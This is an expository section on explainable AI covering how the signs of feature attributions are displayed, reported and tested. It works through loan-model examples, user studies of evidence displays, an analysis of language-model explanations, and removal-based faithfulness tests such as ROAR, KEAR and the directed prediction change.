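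A colour scale can reverse a contribution's apparent sign. Many charts of signed values use a scale from blue through white to red, and software may stretch it from the lowest value to the highest. If the values run from −1 to +3, white falls at +1. A feature with a contribution of +0.5 then looks blue, as if it counted against the outcome, and features that contribute nothing look even bluer. Setting the limits to −3 and +3 puts white back at zero. Printing plus and minus signs also helps readers who can't tell the two colours apart.

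### A minimum report

In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to say whether the displayed attributions are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, thresholded or recoloured. This request is easy to overlook, since it shares an item with the definition of the features, and it is missing from both example reports in their paper. The checklist also omits the amount of evidence on each side.

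A short report for one decision can cover both. The table applies it to applicant B from the earlier loan example.

| Item | Applicant B |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does the model favour approval, compared with the average applicant? |
| Net score | +0.5, a probability of 0.62 |
| Positive total | 3.1 |
| Largest supporting features | Income +1.9, tenure +1.2, all others 0 |
| Negative total | 2.6 |
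| Largest opposing features | Debt −2.6, all others 0 |
| Choices that fixed the signs | Logit for approval; average applicant as baseline; SHAP with independent features |
| Display | Signed values, not rescaled |

For a reader who wants only one sentence, this can be shortened to "Compared with the average applicant, income and job tenure raised the score by 3.1 and debt lowered it by 2.6, which leaves a small margin in favour of approval." The wording "lowered it" leaves open the possibility that debt is a suppressor variable. Readers who want the positive-to-negative ratio can calculate it from the two totals.

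The totals depend on how the lender groups the features. If it splits B's debt into a mortgage at −3.0 and card debt at +0.4, the positive total rises to 3.5 and the negative total to 3.0, while the net score stays at +0.5. Reports are therefore comparable only if they use the same features.

### Mistaking the model for the world

A well-designed chart can still mislead people who think it describes the world rather than a model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42 per cent clearly drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, and another 15 per cent used ambiguous wording. Of the first group, 76 per cent appeared in top journals.

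The mistaken conclusions concerned the direction of a feature's effect, the ranking of features, and which features were most important. In one typical example, the researchers recommended options with a positive mean SHAP value because they assumed these options had positive effects on the outcome.

That advice can go wrong in the lender's model. An applicant who owes $10,000 less than average gets a contribution of −0.1 × (−10) = +1.0 from debt. At a branch where most people owe little, debt would have a positive mean SHAP value, and a manager who followed the advice would tell customers to borrow more. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's difference from its mean. Here the result is 1.0 / (−10) = −0.1 for each extra $1,000, which has the correct sign.

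They also simulated 5,000 loan applications with a known approval rule and trained a neural network that predicted the outcomes with 86 per cent accuracy. For one approved applicant, whom they call John, late payments had the largest positive SHAP value, although the true rule penalises them. The value was positive because John had no late payments, while the average applicant had about twelve. John was also married, which the true rule slightly favours, but marriage got a negative SHAP value. Comparison with the average applicant can't explain this, so the network had probably learned the weak effect of marriage wrongly.

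Ragodos and colleagues then measured how often the signs of SHAP values matched the true effects, and SHAP did poorly. This test is a bad way to judge SHAP as an explanation of the model. In a linear model, a SHAP value changes sign when the feature crosses its average, so even perfect values would fail the test for about half of the applicants on a typical feature. The test does show why the sign should not be read as the direction of an effect. The researchers conclude that these explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data, which must be tested with other methods.

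Some scientific summaries lose the sign of the evidence because they combine methods that treat sign differently. *A Study on the Robustness and Stability of Explainable Deep Learning* (Gutiérrez-Mondragón, Vellido and König, 2024) explains a network that classifies a receptor protein as active, inactive or intermediate. It looks for amino acids that LRP, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps all mark as relevant, since agreement reasonably makes a finding more trustworthy. The paper notes that saliency maps, unlike the other methods, show only positive contributions. Agreement among all four therefore can't confirm that an amino acid counted against a state. If the maps are ordinary absolute gradients, it is also wrong to call their values "positive contributions", because they are magnitudes.

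### Does showing the sign help people?

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked 480 people, 80 in each of six groups, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone completed a tutorial and then judged 20 reviews. One group got no further help. Another saw the ten most important words for a linear classifier in shades of blue, and a third saw the ten words in green if they suggested a genuine review and in red if they suggested a fake one.

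People without help were right about 60 per cent of the time. The blue highlights made no significant difference, while the green and red ones raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. Adding the classifier's prediction, its stated accuracy and written guidelines brought no further significant improvement.

This is good evidence that a display without signs can be nearly useless for a decision, but weaker evidence that people weigh the two sides. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time, so anyone who saw mostly red words could guess its prediction and follow it. Participants in a smaller interview study also said they didn't understand why particular words suggested a fake review. "Chicago", for example, suggested one because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city rather than specific places.

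### Experiments with evidence for several options

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the decision to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual practice of "recommend and defend", in which a system gives an answer and explains why it is correct. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing such systems on formal models of argument.

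One way to compute the evidence is the weight of evidence, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) adapts from an older statistical idea:

woe(h : xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) ]

Here h is a hypothesis and xᵢ is one observed feature. The weight of xᵢ is the change in the log odds of h after someone observes xᵢ, and it is positive if xᵢ is more common when h is true. Suppose 60 per cent of flu patients and 20 per cent of other patients sneeze. Sneezing then has a weight of log 3 = +1.10 for flu. If 10 per cent of flu patients and 40 per cent of others have no fatigue, the absence of fatigue has a weight of log 0.25 = −1.39. If the two symptoms are independent within each group, the weights add up to −0.29, so a probability of 0.50 before the examination falls to 0.43.

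Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used this measure in an experiment with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. The other two groups did not see the prediction. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

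| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, where lower is better | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The group that saw evidence for all three prices gave the best probability estimates and took no longer than the others. All three groups saw positive and negative evidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether showing the signs helps. Hiding the prediction seems to have reduced agreement with wrong predictions, since the second and third groups did about equally well when the model was wrong. Showing the other two prices mainly helped people use the model when it was right.

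The design also favoured hiding the prediction, because the model in the study was wrong half the time and few people would use such a model. The third group agreed with wrong predictions 21 percentage points less often than the first group, and with right ones 7 points less often. If those differences stayed the same for a better model, people would do better seeing the prediction once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time.

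Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, found a pattern that fits this estimate. They asked 140 people to sort news items into three categories with the help of LIME, using positively weighted words as evidence for a category and negatively weighted words as evidence against it. When the model was right 90 per cent of the time, people who got a recommendation were significantly more accurate than people who got evidence on every category. When the model was right 65 per cent of the time, the evidence group relied less on wrong predictions and was more accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. Each combination of model and display had only about 23 participants.

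Showing people evidence on both sides can still mislead them. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Some noticed that the evidence for two prices was almost evenly balanced and became less certain, which is how the display should work. For one expensive house, however, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, and every participant wrongly chose medium.

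A more recent experiment looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated each person's threshold as

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where H is the share of real themes the person accepted, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person needs less evidence to say yes.

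| Help | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09, not significant |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Adding tools to explore alternatives to a recommendation barely changed its effect on the threshold, which suggests that opposing evidence may have little effect once people have seen an answer. Exploration without a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.09, about half the drop for a plain recommendation, so this is weak evidence that it leaves the threshold unchanged. A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, because people without AI were very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16 where 0 is neutral, and the best threshold depends on which mistakes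 are worse. Benk and Miller also found that exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

Simply offering an alternative doesn't solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly. On questions the model got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

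Research on explanations in general is similarly mixed. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which explanations improved people's reliance on AI, made little difference or made over-reliance worse. It also describes an aviation study in which pilots preferred continuous support to recommendations and were less likely to rely on it uncritically.

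Only the hotel-review experiment isolates the effect of showing whether evidence is positive or negative, and none of these experiments compares a net score with separate positive and negative totals. The minimum report above is therefore justified by arithmetic, and these experiments don't show that it helps people make better decisions. When a model is unreliable, the experiments support showing evidence for the main alternatives and withholding the recommendation.

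### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which have no signed scores to check. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined whether such explanations mention words both for and against the answer. The language model DeepSeek-R1 classified about 102,000 IMDB film reviews, AG News items and short WikiOntology descriptions, and explained each answer.

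To find the evidence in each text, Patil trained separate linear classifiers on the same tasks. A word's contribution is its weight in the classifier multiplied by a measure of how prominent it is in the text. Patil took up to five of the strongest supporting words and five of the strongest contradicting ones, and calculated the share of each that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. Repeating this with three and seven words gave similar patterns. The asymmetry is

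(S_correct − S_wrong) − (C_correct − C_wrong)

where S is the average share of supporting words and C is the average share of contradicting words, for correct and wrong answers. The table shows the results for five words and a logistic regression classifier.

| Texts | Correct answers: S, C | Wrong answers: S, C | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.52, 0.12 | 0.30, 0.21 | 0.30 |
| AG News | 0.53, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.16 |
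| IMDB | 0.28, 0.13 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.13 |

Patil reports asymmetry values from 0.11 to 0.37 across all settings. They depend partly on the classifier. On AG News, replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine, another linear classifier, raises the asymmetry from 0.16 to 0.27.

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, the share of supporting words that its explanations mentioned was two to four times the share of contradicting words. That could mean that the explanations leave out opposing evidence, but the asymmetry only measures how the balance differs between correct and wrong answers. The word matching also doesn't distinguish words used as reasons from words mentioned as objections. For example, "The reviewer calls the plot boring but loves the film" counts as mentioning a contradicting word, although a balanced explanation should contain this kind of sentence.

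The main limitation is that the evidence comes from the outside classifiers rather than from DeepSeek-R1. Patil describes the contradicting words as those that count against the classifier's own predicted class. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a business story as technology and cites the word "software", while the classifier correctly predicts business. "Software" then counts as contradicting evidence, even though it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. Some of the asymmetry may therefore reflect only disagreement between the two models.

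Patil tested whether the words affect DeepSeek-R1 by deleting them from the AG News items. Accuracy was 85.4 per cent after deleting random words, 84.8 per cent after deleting supporting words and 87.7 per cent after deleting contradicting ones. Compared with random deletion, deleting the contradicting words corrected 270 answers and made 98 wrong. The classifiers' words clearly matter to DeepSeek-R1, but the effect is small, and the test doesn't show that any particular explanation identifies the words behind the model's answer. A more direct check for a single text is to delete the phrase that an explanation cites and run the language model again.

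## Testing whether an explanation has the signs right

Most automatic tests of an explanation delete the features it ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. A test that handles signs incorrectly can fail a correct explanation or pass a wrong one.

### Remove and retrain

Deleting pixels produces images unlike any the model has seen, and the model may fail on them for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

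ROAR (remove and retrain) tests an explanation method by replacing the pixels it scores highest in every training and test image, training new networks from scratch on the altered images, and comparing their accuracy with the result of random removal. If the method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when 10 per cent of the pixels remain. In the last column, Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scored 90 per cent, as ROAR requires. In the middle column, they kept the highest-scored 10 per cent.

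| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Gradients | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 53.4 | 10.4 |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal in the ROAR test, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over such copies, so both discard the sign.

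Hooker and colleagues also squared the ordinary maps without averaging, which ranks pixels by magnitude. The methods went from slightly worse than random to slightly better. They suggest that magnitude may be a better guide to importance than direction, and that negative signals may matter as much as positive ones.

### How negative features leak the label

Cai and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to what they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features remain. These features often carry a lot of information about the task, and the retrained network can learn from them.

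Theorem 1 of their paper concerns two separate groups of features. The first group, S₁, is the primary evidence for a class y. The second, S₂, also carries information about y, but more about another class. The theorem states that highest-first removal makes S₂ more informative about y than it was before:

Ĩ(S₂; y) > I(S₂; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the tilde marks the altered dataset.

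The proof covers features shared by two classes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of each of the ten digits, and a vertical stroke appears in 900 of the ones, 600 of the sevens and none of the other digits. The stroke is positive evidence in an explanation of "1" and negative evidence in an explanation of "7". ROAR therefore removes it from the ones and leaves it in the sevens.

| Dataset | Images with the stroke | Share that are sevens | Information about "7" |
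|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,500 | 40% | 0.09 bits |
| After ROAR | 600 | 100% | 0.23 bits |

A retrained network can recognise 600 sevens from the stroke alone, although the original network treated the stroke as evidence against a seven. The explanation was right about the original network, but the high accuracy after retraining makes the explanation look wrong.

The theorem can fail even when its conditions are met, because its proof uses a first-order approximation that breaks down when the feature is removed from many images. Take three classes of 1,000 images each, and a feature that appears in every image of the first class, 100 images of the second and none of the third. Removing it from the first class lowers its information about the second from 0.13 to 0.05 bits, because seeing the feature had almost ruled out the second class and no longer does. The leak is real, but its size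 and even its direction depend on the data.

### Ranking by magnitude, keeping and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues propose three remedies:

- |ROAR| removes the features with the largest magnitudes first, so strong negative features go too.
- KEAR (keep and retrain) keeps the highest-scored features and removes the rest. Higher accuracy is better in this test.
- KAFT-C also keeps the highest-scored features, but it fine-tunes only the network's final classification layer instead of training a new network.

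KAFT-C is about 100 times as fast as KEAR if it uses a tenth of the training images for a tenth of the epochs (passes through the data). Cai and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs, while full training took 30, 80 or 300, depending on the network. With a tenth of the images, this implies that fine-tuning is roughly 30, 80 or 300 times as fast as full training. Freezing the other layers also keeps the tested network closer to the one that the explanation describes.

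They compared the schemes on MNIST digits and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, first for ROAR and then for KEAR.

| Images and network | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 78.6 | 88.9, 94.4 | 89.3, 97.3 | 97.0, 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 63.3 | 74.1, 72.6 | 84.2, 83.5 | 79.5, 83.9 |
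| STL-10, EfficientNet-B0 | 60.2 | 62.2, 60.4 | 65.9, 62.7 | 60.7, 72.0 |

No method beat random removal under ROAR, and integrated gradients came last on MNIST but first on STL-10. Under KEAR, integrated gradients came first every time. Cai and colleagues count this in KEAR's favour because they had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win. That is weak support, since the test is meant to check such expectations.

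Comparing the two schemes may be more useful than either result alone. Both keep a tenth of the pixels, so if the signs are right, a new network should perform better when trained on the most positive tenth than on the most negative tenth. Integrated gradients passes this check on all three datasets. Gradients and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST, where the sign of a gradient is meaningful because the digits are always white.

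Cai and colleagues report their largest difference alongside a photograph labelled "kite", explained with integrated gradients. The photographs altered under KEAR and ROAR look similar, but retraining gave over 20 per cent higher accuracy with KEAR than with ROAR. |ROAR| gave the lowest accuracy, 6 per cent below random removal. KEAR's advantage for integrated gradients was smaller on the three collections in the table, between 2 and 11 percentage points.

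### Integrated gradients on a Swin transformer

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used KAFT-C and a version that removes the largest magnitudes first. They tested ResNet-50 and SwinT, a small Swin transformer. The table shows accuracy with 40 per cent of the pixels removed. A good explanation should score above random in the "keep" columns and below random in the "remove" columns.

| Method | ResNet-50, keep | ResNet-50, remove | SwinT, keep | SwinT, remove |
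|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Gradient × input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Expected gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

Integrated gradients worked well on ResNet-50. On SwinT, it was only a little better than random in the keep test and slightly worse in the removal test. Cai and colleagues also show SwinT examples in which the method gives high scores to uninformative parts of the image.

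They suggest two possible causes. The first is saturation. The network's output may barely change along much of the path from the baseline to the image, so the gradients from that stretch dominate the average. Gradient × input uses a single point and gives similar results, which supports this explanation. The second is cancellation between interacting features, which they illustrate with the earlier example of (x₁ − x₂)².

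Cai and colleagues argue that averaging over several paths would reduce the cancellation. They think this is why the smoothed version, which adds noise to the points along the path, does better. But this can't explain their own example, because the gradient of (x₁ − x₂)² with respect to x₁ is 2(x₁ − x₂), and adding independent, zero-mean noise to both features leaves its average at zero. The noise may instead help by moving points out of the saturated region. Recording the gradients along the path would show whether saturation occurs, but the experiments don't separate the two causes.

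### What these tests miss

|ROAR| ranks features by magnitude, so it gives the same result if someone reverses every sign in an explanation, and it can't show whether the signs are right. Ranking by magnitude is the right choice when the question is which features are relevant, whatever class they support.

Tests that keep the highest-scored features have a different gap. They barely check whether an explanation has identified the opposing features, at least until they have kept all the positive ones. In the earlier loan example, applicant B's contributions were +1.9 for income, +1.2 for job tenure and −2.6 for debt. A test that keeps the top two features would keep income and tenure, and its result would be the same if the explanation had scored debt at −0.1 or clipped it to zero.

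They can also reward a method for leaking the class through its choice of pixels. KEAR keeps the vertical stroke in the ones and may remove it from the sevens, which would make the stroke a perfect sign of a "1". In an extreme case, a method could give the highest scores to the top left corner of every cat photograph and the top right corner of every dog photograph. A retrained network could then classify the photographs by the position of the remaining pixels, even if the original network had ignored both corners. Freezing most of the network, as KAFT-C does, probably reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

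The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing scattered random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy after removing half the pixels was 71 per cent with scattered pixels and 28 per cent with a rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the model.

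Blurring an explanation has a similar effect. Song and colleagues blurred maps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add information about the model, and ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. They mostly used squared maps, so ranking by magnitude does not solve this problem. The same effect may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects. VarGrad's top 10 per cent of pixels were less useful to a new network than a random 10 per cent (see the first table), probably because scattered pixels preserve more of the picture.

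### Removing each side separately

Checking the signs directly does not require retraining the model. Setting the features with positive attributions to their baseline values and running the model again should give a lower score, and doing the same for the features with negative attributions should give a higher one.

For applicant B, whose logit is +0.5, the results are:

| Features set to the average | Predicted change | New logit | New probability of approval |
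|---|---|---|---|
| Income and tenure | −3.1 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| Debt | +2.6 | +3.1 | 0.96 |

Reporting both results is important because a good combined score, such as BiCAM's, can come mostly from the positive side. Keeping the direction of each change also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes prediction gap on important features, a measure that alters the top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the model's output. An explanation that wrongly showed B's debt as support would score well on this measure, because changing the debt moves the output a lot.

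Infidelity, the measure used in CAFE's tests on real data, takes direction into account. Sarpong and Commey define it as the average squared error of the predicted changes. If we alter only B's debt, setting it to the average, the signed explanation has an error of 0. The clipped explanation predicts no change, so its error is 2.6² = 6.8. The explanation with magnitudes predicts a fall of 2.6 instead of a rise of 2.6, so its error is 5.2² = 27.0.

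A check can fail because features interact, even when the sign is right. In the earlier hospital example, SHAP gave a normal temperature an attribution of −0.5, but returning the temperature to its baseline changes nothing once the patient has taken the fever-reducing drug. Testing the features in pairs would identify the interaction.

For images, it helps to repeat the check with a second kind of replacement, such as blurring, because the first may create patterns that affect the score. It also helps to remove random regions of the same size and shape for comparison. If removing those also lowers the score, a drop after removing the positive regions is weaker evidence that their signs are right.

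### Directed Prediction Change

Raw gradients need a different check because they predict the effect of increasing a feature, and replacing a feature may increase or decrease it. In the earlier example of a grey pixel with a gradient of +2, replacing the pixel with black lowers the score by 0.8, and replacing it with white raises the score by 1.2. The gradient correctly predicts both changes, but a test that accepts a positive sign only if the score falls would count the second as an error.

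Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for this by multiplying each change in the score by two signs:

directed change = sign(aᵢ) × sign(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × change in score

Here aᵢ is the explanation's gradient for feature i, xᵢ is the feature's original value and x′ᵢ is its replacement. The formula is written so that a correct sign gives a negative number, as in ordinary removal tests.

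| Sign in the explanation | Replacement | Change in score | Directed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| + (correct) | Black | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| + (correct) | White | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| − (wrong) | Black | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| − (wrong) | White | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The full test replaces features one at a time, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order. Its result is a weighted area between the two curves.

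Iselborn and colleagues tested it on home-equity loan records with 20 features and on about 77,000 skin images, using a linear model and a neural network for each. With the ordinary removal test, gradients did barely better than random scores on the linear models, even though a linear model's gradient is exactly its weights. With the directed test, gradients did clearly better than the other methods.

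The directed test has the opposite weakness. On the loan records, a version of SHAP often scored worse than random on this test for the linear model. SHAP values already include the direction of the difference from the baseline, so including it again can make a correct sign wrong. The directed test suits gradients, but contributions need ordinary removal, because a perfect explanation can fail the wrong test.

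Infidelity can also test gradients, but it relies on random alterations. For the skin images, Iselborn and colleagues used 640 alterations for infidelity. The directed test needed only 40 runs of the model per explanation and was typically about ten times as fast. It also gives the same result every time.

Directed scores and infidelity mostly agreed. Better explanations have higher directed scores and lower infidelity, so agreement means a negative correlation. The correlations for the four models ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. Those figures exclude LIME, which the researchers ran with far more settings than the other methods. For LIME on the loan network, the correlation was +0.70, so the measures ranked its settings in roughly opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to unusual settings and nearly identical infidelity scores, and they consider the directed test more reliable.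 They may be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

The directed test works less well on images. If each of the 20 steps replaces an equal share of a 224 by 224 picture, each step changes about 2,500 pixels at once. The test adds up their attributions and their changes before taking the signs, so positive and negative pixels can cancel within the test.

### Comparing methods and using known effects

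Another way to look for sign errors is to compare two explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 19 said that two explanations disagree if the signs of their top features don't match. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another.

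Their sign agreement measure takes the k features with the largest magnitudes from each explanation and calculates the share that appear in both lists with the same sign. Signed rank agreement also requires the same position in both lists. If we compare the signed and magnitude explanations for applicant B with k = 2, both lists contain debt and income, but only income has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.5. For applicant A, debt's sign also differs, but debt ranks third and is left out, so sign agreement is 1 and the measure can miss a sign error when k is small.

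Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. For the texts, signed rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs divided into large regions, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top features and had a sign agreement of 0.92, so they nearly always gave the same sign to a feature that both selected.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement arises because methods measure effects differently. Methods can also share a flaw and agree on a wrong answer, as five did when they all gave zeros for XNOR. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition, as some participants in a second study by Krishna and colleagues did, is especially risky because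 it makes surprising model behaviour harder to discover.

A model with known effects provides a firmer test. Koenen and Wright generate data from the rule

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

and train a network on it. X₂ has an average of 2, and X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, so its average is 0.5. The table shows the correct values for a case with X₂ = 1 and X₃ = −1.

| Feature | Contribution, zero baseline | Contribution, average baseline | Gradient |
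|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| X₃ = −1 | +1 | +0.75 | −2 |

Each feature has a positive value in one column and a negative value in another, even though the rule is the same. The tester therefore has to decide which quantity the method should return before checking its signs. For features that cancel each other, the tester also has to define the correct score, and that choice largely determined the ranking in CAFE's synthetic test.

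A trained network may not have learned the rule exactly, so what looks like an error in the explanation could be an error in the network. Writing the rule directly as a program and explaining that program avoids this problem, but this only works for explanation methods that don't need a neural network.

### Localisation measures that ignore negative values

Localisation measures check whether a heatmap highlights the right part of an image. Some count only positive values:

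share inside the region = Σ over the region of max(aᵢ, 0) / Σ over the image of max(aᵢ, 0)

*Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* describes a measure of this kind from earlier work and includes an experiment in which it would be misleading. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, using data in which smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. In the average heatmap for smiling people with neckties, the necktie area was strongly negative.

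Suppose the face in such a heatmap has a total of +6, the necktie −4 and everything else 0. The necktie's share of the positive values is 0 / 6 = 0, so the network seems to ignore neckties. The share would also be 0 if the necktie's total were 0 or −40, so a test that counts only positive values can't detect a negative score that is missing, too large or in the wrong place. The necktie's share of the magnitudes is 4 / 10 = 0.4, which shows that the necktie matters but not in which direction.

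Subtracting signed values can still give a misleading result. Sztukiewicz and colleagues test whether a correction has made a network rely less on neckties by subtracting the corrected network's values from the original ones and treating a positive average as success. If the correction changes a pixel's value from −4 to 0, the difference is −4, which looks like a failure even though the necktie has stopped influencing the score. Reporting the positive and negative totals inside the necktie region, before and after the correction, avoids this mistake.

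### A checklist for testing signs

The steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Write down whether the numbers are contributions, gradients or measures of relevance. For contributions, add the score and the baseline. For relevance, magnitudes are suitable and the sign checks below don't apply.
2. Explain the negated score as well, and check that every sign flips.
3. Run the method on a simple formula that has at least one supporting feature, one opposing feature and one pair that cancels. Decide on the correct answers first.
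4. Replace the positive features of a real case with their baseline values and record the change in the score, then do the same for the negative features. For gradients, use small changes or the directed test.
5. Repeat step 4 with random features of the same number, size and shape, and with a second kind of replacement. If a sign still seems wrong, test pairs of features before blaming the explanation.
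6. Measure infidelity or the directed change over many cases, and report the results for positive and negative features separately.
7. If the image has a region that should or shouldn't matter, give its positive and negative totals.
8. Compare the signs with those of another method that measures the same quantity, and investigate any large feature on which they differ by changing it and running the model.
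9. Retrain only if the question is how much useful information the selected features contain. Report results for keeping the highest scores, removing the highest scores and removing the largest magnitudes, and include a blurred version of the map as a control.
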